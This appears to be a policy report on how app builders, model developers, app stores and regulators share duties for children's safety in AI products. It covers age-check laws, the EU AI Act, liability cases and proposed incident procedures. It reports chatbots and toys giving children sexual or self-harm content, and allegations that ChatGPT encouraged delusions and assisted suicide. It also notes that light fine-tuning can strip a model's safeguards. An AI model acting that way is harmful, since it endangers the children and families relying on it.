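| Telegram | Apple | Apple removed the app | Installed copies and the Mac version | Telegram deleted the material and banned the user |
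| Character.AI | The company, by announcing its bankruptcy | State attorneys general objected to the sale of chats | The service | Company plans to leave under-18s' data out of the sale |

Companies tended to use whichever control they already had. OpenAI cut off a customer, Apple removed apps and Amazon took down a listing. These steps can be quick, but each leaves part of the product in use. Repairing the product usually fell to the app builder, and outsiders rarely checked the result. Kumma is the clearest exception, because PIRG retested the bear.

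The cases also suggest that companies respond faster to reporters' questions than to other warnings. Apple and Amazon both acted after journalists contacted them, while eSafety's guide and the Herald Sun's story had not led Apple to remove Talkie. Bad publicity may explain the difference, but so may better evidence, since reporters often have recordings and screenshots while a parent may have only a child's description.

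These incidents are a skewed sample. If OpenAI's software flagged a dangerous toy in its first week and the company suspended the maker, the public wouldn't hear about it. Outsiders uncovered most of these cases, but that doesn't show that internal teams usually miss such faults. Telegram says it removed more than 337,900 groups and channels related to child sexual abuse material in 2026, and the public heard about almost none of them individually. We know that Apple found such material from one user only because Apple removed a famous app from its store.

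The sample probably also leaves out many failures. Campaigners look for replies that are shocking in a short video, such as a teddy bear discussing sex. The harm a companion character can do over several weeks is much harder to record.

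## How laws and courts have divided the duties

OpenAI suspended Kumma's maker and Apple removed Talkie under their own rules, after outsiders had publicised the problems. A law can require companies to act earlier, but legislatures have placed that duty on different companies. For age checks, Texas starts with the app store and California with the operating system, while Australia gives duties to several companies. Courts have decided very little so far about which company pays when a product harms a child.

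### Three laws on checking age

The Texas App Store Accountability Act (SB 2420) makes app stores responsible for the first age check. When someone in Texas creates an account, the store must use a "commercially reasonable" method to verify whether they are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult, according to the Texas Legislature's official bill analysis, *S.B. 2420*. The store must link a minor's account to a parent's and get the parent's consent before the minor downloads an app or buys anything in one.

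Texas also requires the store to verify that the adult has legal authority to make decisions for the child. A chart from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) identifies this as a difference from similar laws in Utah and Louisiana. This could be hard to verify, because a credit card is some evidence that a person is an adult but not that she is the child's mother.

App builders must rate their apps for the four age groups, tell the store about significant changes, and use the age and consent information they receive. The law protects a builder whose rating is wrong if the builder applied widely adopted industry standards consistently and in good faith, and the store may rely on the rating in good faith. Texas parents therefore base their decisions on the same self-reported ratings that failed in the Tech Transparency Project's test. A builder that rated its nudify app 4+ could hardly claim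 good faith, but someone would first have to discover the false rating.

The Act defines an app store broadly, as any public website or service that distributes software from its developer to users of mobile devices. *New Texas Law Imposes Significant New Requirements on App Developers* warns that this may include platforms not usually marketed as app stores. OpenAI might have to consider whether a custom chatbot in its GPT Store is a "software application". But a companion service that runs in a browser involves no download, so a parent would probably never be asked for consent.

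California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) requires operating-system providers to ask for the user's age or birthdate when someone sets up an account, and to send apps a signal with the user's age bracket. App builders must request the signal and, as KGI quotes the law, "use that signal to comply with applicable law". The law does not require parental consent or a check of the birthdate against a document. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a further six months for devices set up before then.

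AB 1043 also treats a builder that receives a signal as knowing the user's age range, so the builder can no longer avoid rules about minors by never asking how old its users are. If the builder has clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong, it must use that information instead. The builder of a companion app might have such information if a user with an adult's account keeps mentioning her eighth-grade homework.

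Australia's codes divide the duties among more kinds of companies. Industry groups drafted the codes and eSafety registered them, which made them enforceable with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes for search engines, hosting companies and internet providers started on 27 December 2025. Those for app stores, device makers, social media and AI chatbots started on 9 March 2026. App stores must keep children from downloading adult apps, device makers must offer safety settings for children, and the builder of a high-risk chatbot must check users' ages before providing sexual content or material that encourages self-harm.

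A separate Australian standard, in force since December 2024, covers sites that distribute AI models. It is one of the few laws to give a model-sharing site a duty of its own. In November 2025 eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about people using models from the site to make child abuse material. The new terms require uploaders to reduce that risk.

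| Law | Who establishes age | Who must act on it | Start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 2420 | App store | App store, by requiring a parent's consent; app builder | Planned for January 2026; enforceable since late May 2026 | In force during an appeal |
| California AB 1043 | Operating-system provider, from what the user or parent enters | App builder | January 2027 | Not yet in force |
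| Australia's codes | App store and app builder, depending on the content | App store, device maker, app builder and others | December 2025 and March 2026 | In force |

Suppose a 13-year-old wants a companion app that is rated 13+ but has some sexual characters. In Texas, her parent decides whether she can have it. If the parent agrees, the builder learns her age group, but the law mainly governs access, and other rules cover most of what the characters may say to her. In California, she can download the app without a parent's permission, and the builder must then treat her as a minor under any other law that protects minors. In Australia, the 13+ rating allows her to download the app, but the builder has its own duty to keep her away from the sexual characters.

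Texas's law is strongest when a user downloads an app, which is when the least is known about how the app behaves. Australia's adds a second check in case the first fails, which matters because the first depends on ratings that the app's builders supply. The weakness of Australia's approach is that builders can rely on the stores' checks instead of doing their own, as eSafety found companion apps doing in 2025. The codes at least make this unlawful for the riskiest services.

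### The Texas law in court

On 23 December 2025, nine days before the law was due to take effect, District Judge Robert Pitman blocked it. He compared it to requiring every bookstore to check customers' ages at the door. He applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test to meet, which requires a state to show that a restriction on speech is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, lifted the block on 28 May 2026 but did not explain why until a week later. Goldman (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*, objected that such an unexplained order is virtually impossible to appeal. Goldman opposes all laws that require age checks online, but this procedural objection would apply to any law.

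On 4 June, the Fifth Circuit gave its reasons for lifting the block in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). The court considered Texas likely to win. It reasoned that downloading even a free app is a commercial transaction, because users give their data in exchange, so Texas would need to show only a "reasonable fit" between its methods and its aims. One of the three judges, Haynes, agreed with lifting the block but did not join the reasoning.

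The order also helps builders decide which changes to an app require new consent from a parent, a question Apple leaves to them. The Fifth Circuit read the law to cover any change that could influence whether a parent lets a child keep using the app. A change that made a homework helper flirtatious would surely qualify. It is less clear whether a builder would have to notify the store after its model supplier released an update, since the builder might not know what had changed.

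On 6 July the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to block Texas's app age verification law during the appeal (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026), this does not necessarily make the law constitutional. In 2025 the Court upheld a separate Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check ages, but it has long treated children's access to pornography differently from their access to other material.

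The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal on 4 August. Texas's solicitor general compared the App Store to a shopping mall rather than a bookstore and argued that the law is about contracts between minors and technology companies (Sellers, 2026, *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*). Like a mall, the App Store sells many things that are not speech, such as taxi rides and banking, as well as books and chatbots.

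On 28 October 2026, the full Fifth Circuit agreed to rehear *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, a dispute over another Texas law, on filtering what minors see online. It also cancelled a July opinion by three of its judges, which is no longer current law. The full court's eventual reasoning may affect the dispute over the app store law.

Other states have similar laws but enforce them differently. Utah relies entirely on private lawsuits, while Louisiana does not allow them, according to FPF's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* (2026). Louisiana has delayed its law until 2027. Alabama's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026). California is in a different federal circuit, so the Fifth Circuit's rulings do not bind courts there.

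### Effects since June 2026

Apple says its new rules apply only to accounts created in Texas on or after 4 June 2026. Under these rules, anyone under 18 must belong to a family group and ask a parent before every download, whatever the app's rating, and the parent cannot turn this off. Every account, including an adult's, always shares its age range with app developers.

None of this applies to a 13-year-old who got her iPhone in 2025 unless she opens a new account, so the law will reach most Texas children slowly. In July 2026 some app developers also complained that Apple's tool did not recognise their Texas test accounts as covered by the law, so they could not tell when their duties applied.

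None of this evidence measures whether Texas children are safer. The Tech Transparency Project's October test did not compare Texas with other states. Apple could produce much better evidence by comparing family accounts opened just before 4 June with those opened just after. The two groups of children should be similar, so a difference in the apps they download would probably come from the new rules. Whether parents refused the dangerous apps or approved everything would matter more than the total number of downloads.

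Earlier age-check laws give some reason for caution. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), from New York University's research centre CSMaP, describes research showing that after Louisiana and other states required age checks for pornography, some users hid their location with VPNs and others moved to sites that ignored the law. Sites without age checks also gained many British users in the month after the UK began enforcing its rules. Users of companion apps could similarly move to the browser version or to a model that runs on their own computer, where a child would have fewer protections than in the app store.

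### What the companies want

Meta has argued since 2023 that app stores should get parents' approval before teenagers download apps. Parents would then approve apps in one place, and each app would not need to collect identity documents. KGI attributes lawmakers' interest in this approach largely to lobbying by online services, "most notably Meta".

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, tried to persuade Governor Greg Abbott to veto the Texas law, according to MacRumors' *Apple Bringing App Store Age Verification to Texas* (2026). Apple argued that the law would "undermine the privacy of all users" by requiring sensitive information just to download an app, according to Greenbaum's *Apple's App Store Now Requires Age Verification, But Only In One State* (2026). Cook proposed that parents instead supply a child's age when they create the child's account.

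Google made a narrower objection in 2025, when Utah was considering its law. Google said the law would make app stores send children's age information to millions of developers, including makers of weather apps that have no use for it. It preferred to share ages only with apps that might be risky for children. Google and Meta supported California's law, under which users give a birthdate but don't have to prove it.

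Each company's proposal gives much of the work to somebody else. *The Drive For Age Assurance Is Turning App Stores Into Childhood Regulators* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics describing a "passing of the buck" from online platforms to device makers. She said the platforms do this to avoid both liability and extra steps when users sign up. In the same article, Michael Veale of University College London pointed to figures suggesting that Apple's reviewers have about 13 minutes per app.

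Meta's and Apple's arguments serve their own interests, but each is partly right. Meta has a good case that the store or phone should establish age, because the family has to do it only once and fewer companies handle the evidence. Its case that the store can protect a child inside an app is much weaker, since the store doesn't see the conversations. Apple's privacy objection is strong against a law that makes adults prove their age to download even a calculator, but weaker against California's law, which relies on a typed birthdate. Typing a birthdate is more private than proving one's age, but it is also easy to fake.

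### Whom California counts as a chatbot's operator

Many age-check laws suit chatbots poorly. More than 20 US states require age checks on websites where pornography makes up more than a set share of the content, typically a third. CSMaP points out that a chatbot has no fixed body of content to measure, because it generates each reply on request. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, instead regulates companies that offer a particular kind of chatbot.

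SB 243 defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The term excludes customer-service bots, simple voice assistants, and some video-game characters that talk only about the game.

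An operator must have a procedure for conversations about suicide, such as referring the user to a crisis line, and must publish it. The operator must also disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always make that disclosure, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

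The builder of the 13-year-old's companion app is clearly an operator. If OpenAI only sells that builder access to the model, it probably isn't an operator, because it does not offer the platform to the user. OpenAI may well be an operator of ChatGPT, depending on whether a general assistant counts as able to meet social needs. Apple's status is less certain from the law's wording, since an app store makes apps available, but the law's duties concern how conversations are run and make little sense for a store.

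A talking toy could also fall under the law. The exception for voice assistants covers devices that don't sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to provoke an emotional response. A toy that remembers a child's name and calls itself her friend does both. The law applies even if the toy uses an open-weight model, because it covers whoever offers the chatbot rather than whoever trained the model.

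The rules for minors depend on what the operator knows about a user's age. Until January 2027, an operator that never asks can claim ignorance. After that, California will require it to request the user's age bracket from the operating system, and the law will treat it as knowing the answer.

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If the violator is a one-person business, it may be unable to pay, and the law does not let the injured person sue the model's supplier instead.

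### Model developers and app builders under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers more of the chain. It gives one set of duties to the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the model developer, and another to the provider of an AI system, usually the app builder. A school or business that uses the finished system is a "deployer" and has its own duties.

Since August 2025, model developers have had to give app builders information about their models' capabilities and limitations. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce large-scale, or "systemic", risks. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. App builders must make sure people know they are talking to an AI.

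These rules give builders more information about the developers that supply their models. They do less to inform developers about builders, because the Act contains no general duty for the builder of a companion app to tell the model developer that its users are children. The developer still has to find that out through a contract, a question at sign-up or its own monitoring.

An app builder can become a model provider by changing the model enough. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion pieces of text and a builder trains it further on 100 million, the builder uses about 1/150,000 of the original computing power, because each piece takes about the same amount. That is far below the threshold, and a builder that only writes a system prompt does no further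 training.

Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to safety. Casper and colleagues explain that a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards. A builder that removes them this way remains responsible for its own app, but the Act does not give it the duties of a model developer, even if it publishes the weakened model for others to use.

A company can also take on heavier duties by changing what a system is for. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets into a school. A builder that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and must manage its risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. An ordinary text-based companion app is probably not high-risk. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law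 Review* reported in July 2026.

### The European ban on nudify apps

The same amendment added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Act's bans apply both to companies that put a system on the market or into service and to those that use it professionally. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

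The app's builder is the obvious target, but a builder based outside the EU under a false name may ignore the fine, so the app stores' duties under another law, the Digital Services Act, still matter. That law classes Apple's App Store and Google Play as very large platforms, which must assess and reduce risks to children. The stores can also be liable if they leave up something illegal after learning about it. A campaigner who reports a nudify app to Apple in Europe can now cite a specific ban rather than argue about whether the app breaks Apple's own guidelines.

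The AI Act does not generally treat someone acting privately as a deployer. A schoolboy who makes a fake nude of a classmate would normally fall under criminal law instead, if his country has made it a crime.

### Who must report a serious incident

The duty to report harm depends on the kind of company and the kind of harm. The table covers the main rules that could apply to an AI product for children.

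| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model developer | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, usually the app builder | Serious incidents | National authority | Within 15 days, or 10 for a death |
| California SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incidents | State emergency services office | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
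| California SB 243 | Operator of a companion chatbot | Number of crisis referrals | State suicide prevention office | Yearly, from July 2027 |
| US federal law | Online service that knows of the material | Apparent child sexual abuse material | NCMEC | As soon as reasonably possible |

Suppose a teenager in California dies after weeks of conversation with a companion character. SB 243 requires the builder to report yearly totals, not individual deaths. SB 53 covers developers of the most advanced models and deals mainly with catastrophes, such as an event that kills more than 50 people, so it probably wouldn't require the model's developer to report the death either. If the builder tells nobody, the authorities may first learn of the death from a lawsuit.

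In Europe, the AI Act would require the builder to report the death only if the app were high-risk. The model developer might have to report it if its model is one of the most capable and it learns what happened. But the developer would usually learn of the death from the builder, and these rules don't require the builder to tell it. Nor do they require any company to warn the families of other children who use the same character.

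### Google as a supplier in the Character.AI case

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after long conversations with its characters. She also sued Google and the founders of Character Technologies, who had worked on language models at Google before leaving to start the company. Google had since rehired them and licensed the company's technology.

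In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to go ahead. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and considers only whether they could support a legal case. Conway held that Character.AI could count as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The alleged design faults included failing to confirm users' ages and offering no adequate way to report problems. She also declined, at that point, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

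Google stayed in the case on two theories. The first was that a component maker can be liable for a defective product if it took a substantial part in integrating its component into that product. Garcia alleged that Google had done this with its language-model technology. The second was that Google had helped Character Technologies, including by supplying computing power, while aware of the dangers. Google denied any role in designing or running the app.

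The ruling is a limited threat to ordinary model developers because Garcia's claims relied on an unusually close relationship between Google and Character.AI, with shared founders, shared technology and a licensing deal that news reports valued at $2.7 billion. OpenAI has a much more distant relationship with a companion app that signed up with an email address and a credit card. A plaintiff could still argue that the model itself was defective, but Judge Conway did not have to decide how that argument would apply to a model that thousands of apps use.

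No court will decide the question in this case, because the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, along with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms. A settlement creates no precedent and does not establish that Google did anything wrong. Lawyers can still use the May 2025 ruling as an example of one judge's reasoning, but other courts are free to disagree with it.

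Character.AI's bankruptcy makes the question about suppliers more pressing. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company and leaves people with claims to share its remaining assets, but it does not usually protect other companies they have sued. A family with an unpaid claim would therefore have a strong reason to pursue a solvent supplier such as Google.

App stores have a better defence in the United States. A federal law known as Section 230 generally prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of what someone else supplies. In 2022 a federal judge in California applied it to lawsuits over casino-style games in the Apple, Google and Facebook stores, and let the claims proceed only where they concerned the companies' own processing of payments. Parents suing over a nudify app could make a similar claim, since Apple and Google take a share of subscriptions,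 but the 2022 decision was also an early ruling.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

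OpenAI developed both ChatGPT and the model behind it, so the courts can decide these suits without dividing responsibility between companies. Part of the case would be hard to make against a company that only supplies the model. A parent may have relied on what OpenAI said about ChatGPT, but the parent of a child using a companion app may not know that OpenAI supplies the app's model. Evidence that the model itself tends to encourage delusions would be easier to use against such a supplier.

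California filed a separate suit against OpenAI on 16 November, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's AI agents. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. The suit could affect what courts expect of model developers, but it isn't about children's products.

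The table separates these disputes by how far they have got.

| Dispute | Latest known step | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Texas age checks for pornographic sites | The Supreme Court upheld the law in June 2025 | Ruling on whether the law is constitutional |
| Texas app store law | The Fifth Circuit allowed enforcement in May 2026 and heard the appeal in August | Early ruling |
| Texas content-filtering law | The full Fifth Circuit agreed in October 2026 to rehear the case | No current appeal ruling |
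| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | The parties settled in January 2026 | Early ruling, then a settlement |
| States' suits against OpenAI | The states filed their complaints between June and November 2026 | None yet |

Only the first row contains a final answer from a court, and it concerns websites that publish pornography.

### Component makers under Europe's new liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so EU legislation has resolved the question that the Garcia settlement left open. EU countries must apply the directive to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The harm can include medically recognised damage to mental health.

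The manufacturer of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product if the component made the product defective. An AI model inside a companion app fits the description of a component well. If both the model developer and the app builder are liable, an injured child's family can claim the full amount from either, and the two companies can argue over how to split the cost.

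Contracts cannot take this right away from the family. A clause that makes the builder "solely responsible" may still let the model developer recover from the builder what it pays out, but the developer cannot use the clause as a defence against the child's claim. This partly solves the problem of the builder that cannot pay.

The component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of the company that made that product. A model developer can therefore blame the system prompt if a builder wrote one telling a character to seduce its users. If the prompt forbids romance and the model becomes romantic with users anyway, the builder can blame the model. Many cases will fall in between, and the conversation logs needed to settle them may no longer exist. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a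 company refuses.

Online platforms are less directly responsible. A store or marketplace can be liable if it presents a product in a way that leads consumers to think it is the seller, and if it fails to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month of the injured person's request. Amazon could therefore be liable to a family harmed by a talking toy bunny whose maker nobody can find. If Amazon names an importer, the family must claim from the importer.

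The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a companion app on a model that a volunteer adapted and published, the company is therefore liable and the volunteer is not. If the company has no money, the family may have nobody else to claim from.

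## Proposed arrangements, tested against the cases

Liability law mostly applies after a child has been hurt. Proposals for preventing the harm usually start with one company, whether the app builder, the host platform or the model developer. Another approach makes every company responsible for the whole harm and lets them divide the cost by contract.

Three products are a useful test of these ideas: a toy that runs on a model rented from another company, like the Kumma bear; an 18+ companion app that children use anyway, like Talkie; and a nudify app whose anonymous builder runs an open-weight model.

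### App builders in charge, with an age signal from the phone

The most detailed published proposal is the July 2026 brief from KGI, which makes five recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Hold app builders legally accountable for protecting young users. They control the features that cause harm, so only they can make most of the necessary changes.
2. If the law also gives duties to a company behind the device, choose the operating-system provider. Apps already get information about the device and its user from the operating system, and involving one kind of company avoids conflicting signals.
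3. Limit the provider's duty to sending an age signal, in broad ranges, when an app asks for it and has a legal duty to act on it. Fewer companies then hold data about children.
4. Apply the duty only to mobile devices. About 95% of American teenagers have access to a smartphone, and it is easier to tamper with the software on a desktop computer.
5. Protect competition between app stores. A law that assumes one company runs both the operating system and the store favours Apple and Google.

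KGI's advice covers only laws that give young people safer default settings. An 18+ companion app has to keep them out, and the advice does not cover laws that require this. The builder would still be the company best able to act on the signal, but a wrong signal matters more when it determines whether a 13-year-old can use the app at all.

KGI compares the app builder to a restaurant, which is responsible for serving safe food even though it relies on farmers and distributors. The restaurant manages that risk by choosing and auditing its suppliers and buying insurance. This is the best argument for the arrangement, because the family deals with one company, and that company cannot excuse itself by blaming a supplier.

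The comparison is weaker for a small builder that rents a model. A cook can smell bad fish, but the builder can't inspect the model's training and has little power to demand an audit. Reed and colleagues object to placing the full burden on any one company, because that makes it liable for things it doesn't know about and can't control. KGI's brief deals only with age and gives model developers no role.

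### Host platforms as gatekeepers

Casey Stefanski of the Digital Childhood Alliance, a campaign group, calls app stores "the digital gatekeepers of our children's lives" and says they have had no accountability. Meta and the Texas legislature also favour starting with app stores.

Supporters told Stokel-Walker that children can easily get around separate checks in many apps, while the store is a single point of enforcement. Stores already decide which payment systems and content to allow, so age would be one more thing to check. A store can also act against a builder who is hiding, as Apple can remove a nudify app without knowing who made it.

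Michael Veale objects that reviewers' pay depends on getting apps into the store and keeping developers happy. Stokel-Walker also reports that staff checking apps for Samsung's Galaxy Store averaged six minutes each, and Veale says they usually didn't open the app.

Longer reviews would help, but as KGI points out, a store can only allow or block an entire app. It cannot let a teenager keep an app's homework tools while turning off its romantic characters.

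### Model developers that vet their customers

PIRG's R.J. Cross argues that AI companies should not leave child safety to app builders they have never vetted. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a related proposal for cloud companies to identify customers that train advanced AI, as banks identify theirs. Doing this for API customers is harder because there are many more of them and they send many small, often automated requests.

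Checks on customers might become stricter as risk rises, though PIRG has not set out a full scheme for this. Every customer would prove its identity and describe its product. A customer building for children would also give the intended ages, submit test results, name someone to answer urgent reports, and wait for approval. OpenAI could ask for all this when a customer applies for zero data retention.

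The case for vetting rests on the developer's reach across many apps, since it can compare them and cut off the worst.

But vetting depends on customers telling the truth. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on the use of AI models and found that commercial technology already existed as a basis for 15 of them. Those 15 are ready to use only if the company deploying the model cooperates and the user is not highly capable. A builder can also download an open-weight model without ever contacting its developer.

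### Every company exposed to the whole harm

In 2019 the New Technologies Formation, an expert group advising the European Commission, proposed treating some groups of companies as a "commercial and technological unit". According to Hannes Snellman, a victim could then hold several members of the unit jointly and severally liable, so any one of them might have to pay the full compensation.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* illustrates joint and several liability with a $100,000 injury. Suppose the victim is 1% at fault, a rich company 1% and a poorer company 98%. The victim can collect $99,000 from the rich company, which must then try to recover the poorer company's share.

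According to Pinsent Masons, a court deciding whether companies form a unit would consider whether they market their products together, how far their technology is interdependent, and how specific or exclusive their arrangement is. Google and Character.AI, as the Garcia lawsuit described them, would come closer to meeting this test than most suppliers and customers.

The attraction is that an injured child's family gets paid even if the builder has no money. In the earlier worked example, full exposure also gave companies the strongest reason to check.

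In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) objects that if companies were liable merely for taking part, each would insure against all the damage, including accidents it could not have prevented. The duplicated premiums would discourage useful products. For high-risk AI, Bertolini would let the victim claim from one company, generally the last to deal with the victim, and let that company sue its suppliers. A company that had paid many small claims for the same fault could combine them into a single suit that no individual victim could afford.

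Bertolini's approach works well if the company at the end of the chain is solvent, but the family may get little if that company is Character.AI. Bertolini accepts that joint liability could be added as further protection. The 2019 expert group proposed compulsory insurance where operators such as start-ups are unlikely to be able to pay, as Inside Privacy's *commission expert group report on liability for emerging digital technologies* explains.

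Dividing the cost by contract also favours whichever company writes the contract. According to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*, the European Parliament's research service suggested presuming that companies in the chain owe equal shares, and banning contract terms that waive a company's right to recover money from the others. It made these suggestions for a proposed directive that the Commission has since withdrawn.

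Even under joint liability, victims may receive less compensation if a jury thinks they were partly at fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 199 mock jurors divided fault for harms involving AI, and 36% assigned some to the AI itself. When they learned that an AI system cannot be legally at fault, they often moved its share to the victim or to the person using the AI. If a jury blamed a teenager for confiding in a companion character, her family's compensation would usually fall, however many companies were liable for the rest. Jurors might blame a child less than they blamed the people in the experiment, which used cases such as a fake kidnapping and lost data.

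### How each arrangement handles the three products

An age signal adds nothing for a toy made for three-year-olds, because the user's age is not in doubt, and a signal from the phone that controls the toy would probably describe a parent. Giving the main duty to the builder leaves FoloToy in charge of the testing it had neglected. A marketplace could demand test results, but a toymaker can sell from its own website. Vetting works best here, because OpenAI would have known that it was supplying a toy for young children and could have tried the bear before launch. Mistral would have needed to vet the toy too, since the bear's owner could switch to its model. Joint liability would encourage both developers to do this, although a family could not claim damages for a bear explaining how to light a match unless someone got hurt.

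The age signal is most useful for the companion app. If the phone reports that the user is 13, the builder can't claim it thought she was an adult, but the builder still has to turn away someone who might spend an hour a day on its app. A store can block her from downloading the app but not from using the web version. The model developer learns little when the builder signs up, because the builder truthfully describes a product for adults. In Talkie's case, MiniMax would also be vetting its own subsidiary. Shared liability adds little pressure when the developer owns the builder, unless the store is liable too.

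The builder of the nudify app will ignore any duty it is given. The user's age also matters less, because the girl in the photograph is harmed whether a classmate or an adult makes the image. The model's developer has no API customer to vet, and the victim has no identifiable builder to sue. The only reliable step is to remove the app from the app store, which leaves the web version and installed copies in place. Payment companies and companies that rent out computers could do more, as Civitai's history suggests, but none of the four arrangements gives them any duty.

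| Arrangement | What it secures best | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| App builder, with an age signal | Age limits inside an app, if the builder cooperates | Checks on the builder; repair of faults in the model |
| Host platform | Blocked downloads; removal of apps by hidden builders | Moderation of conversations; web versions and installed copies |
| Model developer | Questions before launch; a cut-off for rented models | Age checks; open-weight models; notice to families |
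| Shared exposure | Compensation; a reason for solvent companies to check | Daily moderation; harms that never reach a court |

### A combined division of duties

The division of duties in the next table is this report's own synthesis. It takes the builder's main duty and the age signal from KGI, and the vetting of toymakers from PIRG. It adds new cross-checks to close the gaps that appeared in the field tests, so that for each part of a task, one company must do the work and another must check it.

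| Part of the task | Must do it | Must check | What they must pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess age | Operating-system provider | App builder, against what it learns from the user | How the provider established the age |
| Signal age | Operating-system provider | App builder, by reporting signals that seem wrong | An age range, on request |
| Enforce age limits | App builder | Host platform, using a child's test account after approval | What each age group can see and do |
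| Set rules | App builder | Model developer, before supplying a product for children | Intended ages, system prompt and test results |
| Detect problems | App builder, in messages and replies | Model developer, with automated checks | Safety identifier and a mark for users who are minors |
| Act on them | App builder | Model developer, by refusing requests | The reason for each block |
| Receive reports | App builder | Host platform, by sending test reports | Every serious report |
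| Stop the harm | App builder | Model developer, by cutting access after a missed deadline | The affected features and model versions |
| Repair | App builder, with its supplier's help if the model is at fault | Host platform, by retesting | Known faults and planned model changes |
| Notify families | App builder | Host platform, by writing to buyers if the builder does not | Which products and dates the fault affected |

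Some products need a different arrangement. A toy for young children has no age signal, so its builder should treat every user as a child. If the builder uses an open-weight model or makes its own, the host platform takes over the model developer's checks. If the product exists only on the web, the nearest substitute for a host platform is the company that rents out the servers, although it may know very little about the product.

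A yes-or-no mark showing whether a user is a minor would let OpenAI's filters apply its age-dependent rules without a name or birthdate. OpenAI would also learn which scrambled labels belong to children, so the law should forbid using the mark for any other purpose.

Contracts could make suppliers cooperate. Reed and colleagues describe a British rule under which financial firms must ensure that the companies they outsource to disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and allow access for audits. The rule binds the firms, but it has led suppliers to offer special terms for financial customers. Under a similar rule for children's products, a toymaker would no longer have to negotiate such terms alone, because every toymaker would need them.

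However, toymakers may not be as valuable to model developers as banks are, so a developer could respond by banning children's products, as Google's API terms already do. Reed and colleagues also warn that regulating foreign suppliers directly could provoke the suppliers' governments and create contradictory national rules.

Others have proposed parts of the information exchange. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* suggests voluntary guidance under which companies that modify models would promptly report incidents to the original developer, and the developer would explain which modifications are likely to increase risk. Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026) describes a letter to six toymakers, including Mattel and FoloToy, that criticizes them for disclosing too little about their models, testing, safeguards and use of children's data.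 Publishing the name of the model in the relaunched Kumma would have cleared up much of the confusion about the toy.

### An incident handover

A division of duties can still fail if the first company to receive a parent's report doesn't pass it on. The following procedure is also a synthesis, and its deadlines are untested judgements.

Before launch, the app builder, model developer, reseller and host platform each name a contact who reads urgent reports. The model developer and the host refuse to supply or list a children's product without one. When a serious report arrives, the companies take these steps:

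1. The company that receives the report opens a case with a number that every other company uses. The case records the product, the time, the model version if known and the safety identifier, but not the child's name or conversation.
2. It alerts the builder and the model developer within four hours if a child may be in immediate danger, and otherwise within two working days. Both preserve any relevant logs.
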